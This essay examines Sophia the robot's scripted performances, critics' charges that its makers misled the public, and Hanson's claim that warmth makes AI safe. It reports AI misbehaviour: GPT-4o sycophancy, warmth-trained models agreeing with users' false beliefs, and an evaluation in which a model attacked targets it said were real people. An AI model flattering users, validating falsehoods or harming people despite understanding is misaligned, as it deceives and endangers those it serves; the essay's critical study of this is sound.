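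Training starts with a model that has already learned language from text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it example conversations and adjust it to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then is trained on the revised versions. Companies combine these methods in different ways and keep many of the details private.

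Character training resembles the part of Hanson's 2010 idea about characters. He was early and correct in expecting companies to invest in them. But a chatbot gets most of its character from examples and ratings before any customer talks to it, so character training is a poor match for his idea of growing up in a family.

The commercial loop has also gone wrong in a way that Hanson's account left out. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A company that trains a character to please its customers can end up with one that flatters them. The reversal shows that a company may correct the problem when people notice it, but people can easily miss flattery aimed at themselves.

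### Do warmth and understanding bring good conduct?

In the Loving AI pilot study, Goertzel, Hanson and their colleagues tested how ten people responded when Sophia behaved lovingly towards them. Each participant put on a heart monitor and answered questionnaires about love, mood and resilience. They then spent 10 to 15 minutes in a private room with only Sophia and someone filming, while the robot led them through conversation, meditation and relaxation exercises. Afterwards they answered the questionnaires again.

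On average, participants reported more loving feelings, more unconditional love for robots and a more pleasant mood, and their heart rates fell. One man who had written "AI IS FAKE" on his first questionnaire said afterwards that he felt disconnected from Sophia, but his heart rate also fell and he reported stronger feelings of love. Participants reported no change in arousal, which the team took as a sign that they were not just giving the answers the researchers wanted. This is weak evidence, because people who have just done a relaxation exercise would hardly expect to report more arousal.

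The study had no matched controls, and the team called its results "preliminary and inconclusive". Ten minutes of meditation might have had the same effect with a human guide or a recording. The night before the last three sessions, the team also programmed Sophia to copy participants' blinks, so the participants in those sessions met a different version of the robot.

In one of these sessions, a fault stopped Sophia from giving instructions for about eight minutes. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, saw through the window in the door that the participant was sitting serenely with his eyes closed, and that Sophia's eyes had closed to match his. The man later said he had had a transcendent experience, the most striking result of the study. Monroe suspected it might have been less profound if the robot had not gone silent.

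Even a larger study with controls would measure people's feelings, not the robot's values. Goertzel himself observed that an AI can make people feel "seen" even when it does not fully understand their experience. Most participants said they knew that Sophia was not judging them and had no ulterior motives. Part of their comfort may have come from Sophia having no mind that could form an opinion of them.

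Ibrahim and colleagues looked at the machine's conduct instead. They first released their experiment in 2025 as *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions that had definite answers. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm versions made more mistakes on every kind of question:

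| Type of question | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 percentage points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 percentage points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 percentage points |

The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. So the warm models were least reliable for people who were unhappy or mistaken, who most needed reliable help.

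To test whether retraining alone caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so warmth did not weaken every kind of good conduct.

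Hanson could fairly object that these models learned a warm style and nobody tried to make them care, whereas a caring person, such as a good doctor, can be both kind and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that other ways of making a model warm might avoid the problem, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. But the customers in Hanson's feedback loop can judge only the style. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that the models may have picked up the trade-off from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If that is right, a robot raised in an affectionate household could learn to tell white lies as well as to be kind.

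A machine that understands the harm it may do can still do it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report from October 2026, describes simulations in which a language model often said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, yet did not attack less as evidence grew that its target was real. Hanson's demand that machines understand people is therefore not enough by itself, and a safety test that only asks a machine for its moral opinion could miss the danger.

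Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts addresses this gap between understanding and motive. He argues that a mother and her baby are the best available model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, because her instincts make it hard for her to ignore the baby's cries. The proposal partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection because engineers would build the instinct rather than expect affection to create it, but nobody yet knows how to build it reliably.

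Even a perfect maternal instinct in an AI might not give people the future they want, because good mothers overrule their babies. They decide what the baby eats and where it sleeps, and they take away anything dangerous even when the baby protests. Mothers give up this control as their children grow up. But people would never catch up with a superintelligence, so a machine that loved them as a mother loves her baby could keep them safe and well fed while making all their important decisions for them.

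## Did Sophia overstate what machines can do?

Hanson's plan depends on people judging a machine partly by its face and conversation. Sophia had a worldwide audience, and many people credited it with understanding and feelings it did not have. Goertzel published reasonably accurate accounts of the software while he was the company's chief scientist. But the company also staged performances that implied that Sophia could do much more, and Hanson endorsed at least one false claim.

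### How Sophia answered a question

Three systems controlled Sophia between 2016 and 2018, as Goertzel explained on his website in June 2018. For speeches, a "timeline editor" played back lines written in advance. For conversation, a chatbot chose from a large stock of prepared replies, and sometimes took an answer from the web or generated one partly at random. The team used the third system, OpenCog, mostly for research. Goertzel wrote that most public appearances relied on the script or the chatbot, and that OpenCog had become stable enough to run the robot live only in the previous few months. According to Riccio, 90% of Sophia's events were scripted at first.

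Riccio and Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first writers, describe what happened in chatbot mode when a listener asked a question such as "Who is the president of Argentina?"

1. As in the Dick android, software finds the listener's face and compares it with stored ones, about 30 in Sophia's case. If one matches, the robot can greet the person by name.
2. The robot records the question and sends the audio over the internet to Google's servers, which return a line of lowercase text with no punctuation.
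3. The dialogue program looks for keywords in the text and searches for a suitable reply among those that the writers have prepared.
4. If it finds no prepared answer about Argentina, it can search the web.
5. Meanwhile the robot moves its head, face and hands in programmed ways, so that it appears to be thinking.
6. A synthetic voice speaks the answer while small motors move the lips and face. Writers can tag a prepared reply so that a smile or a nod comes at the right word.

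The process took seconds when it worked, but the robot often misheard. Brown said that even some British people put on American accents to get better responses, and that a sentence with three or four clauses was hopeless. A writer for the World Economic Forum (2017) asked, "How do you know when to ask me a question?" and Sophia answered, "Alright".

Some of the software was more advanced than the chatbot. Neural networks estimated people's emotions from their voices and expressions, according to National Geographic, and the robot could copy a person's posture. Andrew Spielberg, a doctoral student at MIT, told Quartz in 2017 that Sophia's biggest contribution was probably making many humanlike components work together, although other teams had built better versions of each one. OpenCog's reasoning was still elementary. In 2016 it made simple logical deductions in Han, another Hanson robot,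 and Goertzel called the logic "trivial".

### What has changed since 2018

Goertzel later compared Sophia's chatbot with one Facebook had built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He let the two programs talk to each other for several weeks. In his 2020 AI Podcast interview, he said Facebook's program produced more varied sentences but rambled, while Sophia's was repetitive but could keep a conversation on course longer. He thought neither understood what was going on.

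Language models have since become far better at conversation than either program, but it is unclear whether one now generates Sophia's replies. Hanson Robotics describes Sophia's software as a combination of symbolic reasoning, a knowledge database and learning tools. Hanson's 2025 design gives language models a large role, but it is a proposal for future machines. If Sophia does use a language model, it can answer many questions that no writer anticipated. Its statements about its own life would still need checking, because a language model can fluently describe a childhood that never happened.

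Sophia's recent performances still present it as someone with a life. On 29 April 2026 it sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra. Ho (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that Sophia co-wrote the songs and told the audience about working with its "music coach", Jovanka von Wilsdorf. Sophia said they had written one song when "a close friend of ours was feeling very low". Whoever or whatever wrote that line, it implies that the robot has friends and worries about them. Baterna (2026) reports in *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are* that the university wanted the performance to raise questions of "reality, existence, and embodiment". An audience needs to know who wrote the words to consider those questions properly.

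### The appearances that caused the dispute

In March 2016, soon after Sophia's debut, Hanson interviewed the robot for the business channel CNBC and asked whether it wanted to destroy humans. It said yes and smiled. The clip drew millions of views. Riccio lists the line among several that Brown wrote early on, and says they "did what they were designed to do: draw media attention". Riccio was not at the company in 2016, but he later joined its writing team and had access to its scripts. That October, Sophia claimed on the American news programme *60 Minutes* to be sentient and to have a soul, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Talking 'Sofia' Robot Tells 60 Minutes That It's Sentient*.

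In April 2017 Hanson took Sophia on *The Tonight Show*. The host, Jimmy Fallon, asked whether he was saying the robot was "basically alive". "Oh yeah, she is basically alive," Hanson replied.

Sophia spoke at the United Nations in October 2017. On October 25, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made the robot a citizen. Riccio says the announcement caught Hanson off guard, and that the Saudis never defined what the citizenship meant. The citizenship had no legal force. On the same day, the government announced Neom, a planned $500 billion development where it expected robots to one day outnumber people. The women who wrote most of Sophia's lines wanted the company to give the citizenship back. The company kept it, and the writers added replies about women's rights and social justice to the chatbot.

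In November the UN Development Programme named Sophia its first "Innovation Champion", which made the robot the first nonhuman to hold a UN title. Sophia then promoted innovation at UN events in several countries.

Critics objected to these honours and to the publicity around the robot. Sharma and Cianciolo (2017) titled their Fortune commentary *We’re All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot*. Quartz reported that experts who examined the robot's open-source code agreed that the best description was probably "a chatbot with a face". In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, responded to a Business Insider interview with Sophia. He proposed calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", according to Ghosh, in *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. All three names refer to something that looks convincing but does not work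 as it appears to. LeCun also told the journalists that they were "complicit in this scam".

The critics accused Hanson and his company of making false statements, staging Sophia in a misleading way, and harming public debate and policy.

### Did they make false statements?

"Basically alive" is the clearest example. Fallon supplied the words, and Hanson agreed without qualification, just after explaining that Sophia used AI to understand conversation and form relationships, although nobody expects a careful definition of life on a comedy programme. James Vincent called the remark "grossly misleading" in The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017), but he placed it on Jimmy Kimmel's show rather than Fallon's. Hanson's company now says on its website that robots like Sophia "might simulate life" and that its ultimate aspiration is to bring them to life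 literally.

Goertzel told Ghosh that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. His published accounts support him. In the autumn of 2017 he described the three control systems in an online magazine, and he told The Verge that none of the software was "what I would call AGI". He defended Hanson as an artist who spoke from the heart when he said his sculptures were coming to life. That is a good answer to the charge that Hanson was lying, but Hanson could have been sincere and still wrong. Goertzel also admitted on the podcast that he had not agreed with everything Hanson said about Sophia, and that Hanson himself didn't agree with all of it either.

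Hanson told WIPO in September 2018 that the software gave Sophia "rudimentary understanding" in natural conversation. This claim is harder to judge. In research mode, the robot could look at a door and say whether it was open, which is a rudimentary kind of understanding. It had no comparable understanding of women's rights or the future of humanity when it talked about them. Audiences mostly heard remarks on topics like these, so Hanson's phrase was likely to mislead them even if it accurately described what the robot could do with the door.

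After LeCun's attack, Sophia's Twitter account said the robot was "a bit hurt" and added, "I do not pretend to be who I am not." The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* pointed out that a person wrote this. LeCun answered that the robot "has no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". "Zero" may be too strong, given the example of the door, but he was right that nothing in the software could be hurt. A machine without beliefs cannot lie, but the people who write and publish its words are responsible for them. Goertzel's denial holds for his own technical accounts, but it does not cover the tweet.

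### Did they stage a misleading impression?

A performance can mislead people without containing any false statement. Riccio explains that the writers gave Sophia a backstory in which it was only a few years old and still learning, so that audiences would forgive its mistakes as they forgive a child's. An earlier robot, the Einstein portrait, covered its processing lapses by apologising and saying it had been thinking about black holes. Both techniques made software failures look like personality, and audiences could not easily tell whether a robot had paused to think or was waiting on a slow internet connection.

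Even an expert like Goertzel said that he could not tell which of the three systems was running after three or four minutes of interaction, though he could after half an hour. Most people saw Sophia for less time than that, in clips that journalists or sponsors had chosen.

The company's main defence is that Sophia is partly a work of art. In October 2017 Hanson described himself as part parent, part scientist and engineer, and part artist in UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence* (2017). The next month Goertzel called the robots "fantastic works of art". On 7 March 2018 Hanson told Riccio that Sophia was "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction", and argued that a character limited to today's robots could not "deliver the truth". By May 2025 Hanson Robotics' web page *Sophia* described the robot as a "human-crafted science fiction character"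 as well as a research platform.

This is a reasonable description of Sophia, and Riccio makes a good case that a sculpture, a script and a performance have value even when the technology is ordinary. But the clearest statements that Sophia is fiction came late. Hanson said so in a private meeting, almost a year after *The Tonight Show* and more than four months after the Saudi announcement, and Riccio did not publish the remark until 2021. People who saw Sophia interviewed on a news programme had much less reason than a theatre audience to think they were watching a performance. The company's web page still mixes fiction and fact by calling Sophia a fictional character and then listing its citizenship and UN role as achievements.

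Goertzel also answered that disclosure makes little difference. He recalled Hanson telling him that people would not care how the robot worked because "they want to be drawn into the illusion". To support this, Goertzel described an experiment in Austin, Texas, in which a friend of his secretly controlled the Philip K. Dick android from another room while people talked to it. Afterwards the team took them to meet the operator, but they insisted that they had been talking to Dick. One explanation was that Dick's spirit had animated the operator's mind as he typed.

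The story is only an anecdote, and the people in it learned the truth after the conversation had already left them attached. But if it is typical, it makes the company's position worse. An engineer who knows that people ignore a warning label has to make the product safer. Likewise, if explaining the software does not correct the impression Sophia gives, its makers have to change the performance, for example by having the robot say on stage that a person wrote its speech.

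Goertzel thought the illusion was justified because it was "100% toward a good end". He imagined a feverish Covid patient who responds better to a robot nurse with a warm face, and asked whether it would be so bad if the patient overestimated the robot's compassion. That might be harmless if the robot only brought water, but it would matter a great deal if the patient relied on the robot to notice that she was getting worse.

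### Did they harm public debate and policy?

Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, told The Verge that Sophia's citizenship was "obviously bullshit". She asked how it would affect people to think "you can have a citizen that you can buy". Citizenship protects people partly because nobody can own, copy or switch off a citizen, and Hanson Robotics can do all three to Sophia. Before the pandemic, Riccio counted four or five Sophias touring at once. Hanson Robotics told Quartz that the citizen was the "holistic entity and concept of Sophia", so an identical robot would not have its own identity.

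Goertzel replied that Saudi Arabia's decision to give Sophia citizenship showed a wish to be more progressive, and that robot rights there seemed to go along with gains in human rights, such as letting women drive. But the kingdom had announced the driving reform before it gave Sophia citizenship, so the citizenship cannot have caused the reform, and women still needed a man's permission to marry.

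*Sophia the Robot as a Political Choreography to Advance Economic Interests* (Parviainen and Coeckelbergh, 2024) focuses on who gained from the performances, and argues that Sophia's tour served the commercial interests of the technology industry and its government backers. Riccio's account from inside the company partly supports this. He says that the decision to accept citizenship shows "ethical compromise in the face of potential future investment", and that the writing team had to express Hanson's vision while producing enough event scripts to keep money coming in. Neither point proves that anyone planned the whole tour for political ends. Hanson's surprise in Riyadh suggests that the Saudi government, at least, acted independently.

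Goertzel's broader defence was that Sophia made people take AGI seriously. He told The Verge that explaining probabilistic logic to an audience achieved nothing, but that people who saw a "beautiful smiling robot face" felt that AGI might be near. He expected it within five to ten years, and argued that believing it had already arrived was a smaller error than believing it would never come. AI has advanced so quickly since 2017 that his optimism looks much better now. But the advance came mainly from language models, and Sophia's face was not evidence that it was coming. The two errors also have different consequences, because someone who thinks AGI will never come may fail to prepare for it, while someone who thinks it has arrived may trust a chatbot with a decision today.

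There is little evidence of actual harm. The Verge quoted a social media user who could not tell whether Sophia wrote its own tweets, which shows that some people were confused but not how many. Sophia's citizenship did enter serious legal discussion. *Robot as Legal Person*, a 2021 paper on whether robots should have legal personhood, uses Sophia to introduce the subject but notes that most of the robot's statements come from prepared text. Goertzel would count this discussion as a success, since he wanted people to ask how intelligent a citizen has to be. Vincent thought such questions distracted from existing problems, such as biased algorithms in criminal sentencing. Legal scholars can study both, but public attention is more limited, and Sophia took up a lot of it.

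### A face that wins trust

The dispute over Sophia also exposes a weakness in Hanson's safety argument, which is that a friendly face wins people's trust whether or not the machine deserves it. In a CNBC International video, the case for raising AI among people is that it "earns our trust" because it is "right there in your face". But Sophia relied on Google's servers to turn speech into text and on a team of writers for most of what it said, and people looking at its face could not see any of this.

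In 2017 Sophia told a banking seminar that bonding with people through facial expressions helped it "absorb human values". A company writer, Hank Gerba, had scripted the line with the event's sponsors. Bonding of this kind is the central mechanism in Hanson's safety argument, and the audience heard Sophia say it was already working. At a summit in Beijing the following year, Sophia said that destroying the world was "not something that we robots think about". People had written that line too, just as Brown had written the one about destroying humans, so neither line was evidence of what the machine would do.

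Hanson can answer that Sophia is an early prototype and that a later robot's expressions could reflect its real internal state. Engineers would have to examine the software to confirm this, because they could not tell from the face alone.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and then head of Microsoft AI, made the strongest current case against Hanson's approach in August 2025. His essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* warns about "seemingly conscious AI", which would show the outward signs of consciousness, including memory, a consistent personality and claims about its own feelings, whether or not it experienced anything. Suleyman thought developers could build it within a few years using methods that already existed or soon would. He feared that people would believe in its consciousness strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. He wanted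 companies to stop encouraging that belief and to design AI that presents itself only as AI.

Hanson, by contrast, gives machines the signs of personhood first and hopes that the substance will follow. In 2018 he forecast that androids would have civil rights by 2045. Sophia's history supports Suleyman on one point, since a government gave citizenship to a chatbot with a face eight years before he warned that people would demand it for far more capable systems. But his remedy would only weaken the illusion of personhood. *Robot as Legal Person* notes that some owners name even their Roomba, a flat, round vacuum cleaner, and feel bad when it gets stuck under the sofa.

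If a future machine did have feelings, Suleyman's rule might also hide them from everyone, including the people responsible for its welfare, because the company would have trained the machine to present itself as a mere tool. Hanson's approach would at least let such a machine express them. But companies also have a strong commercial reason to build machines that show feelings they don't have. According to Riccio, Sophia earned $30,000 to $50,000 for each appearance and up to $350,000 for a commercial.
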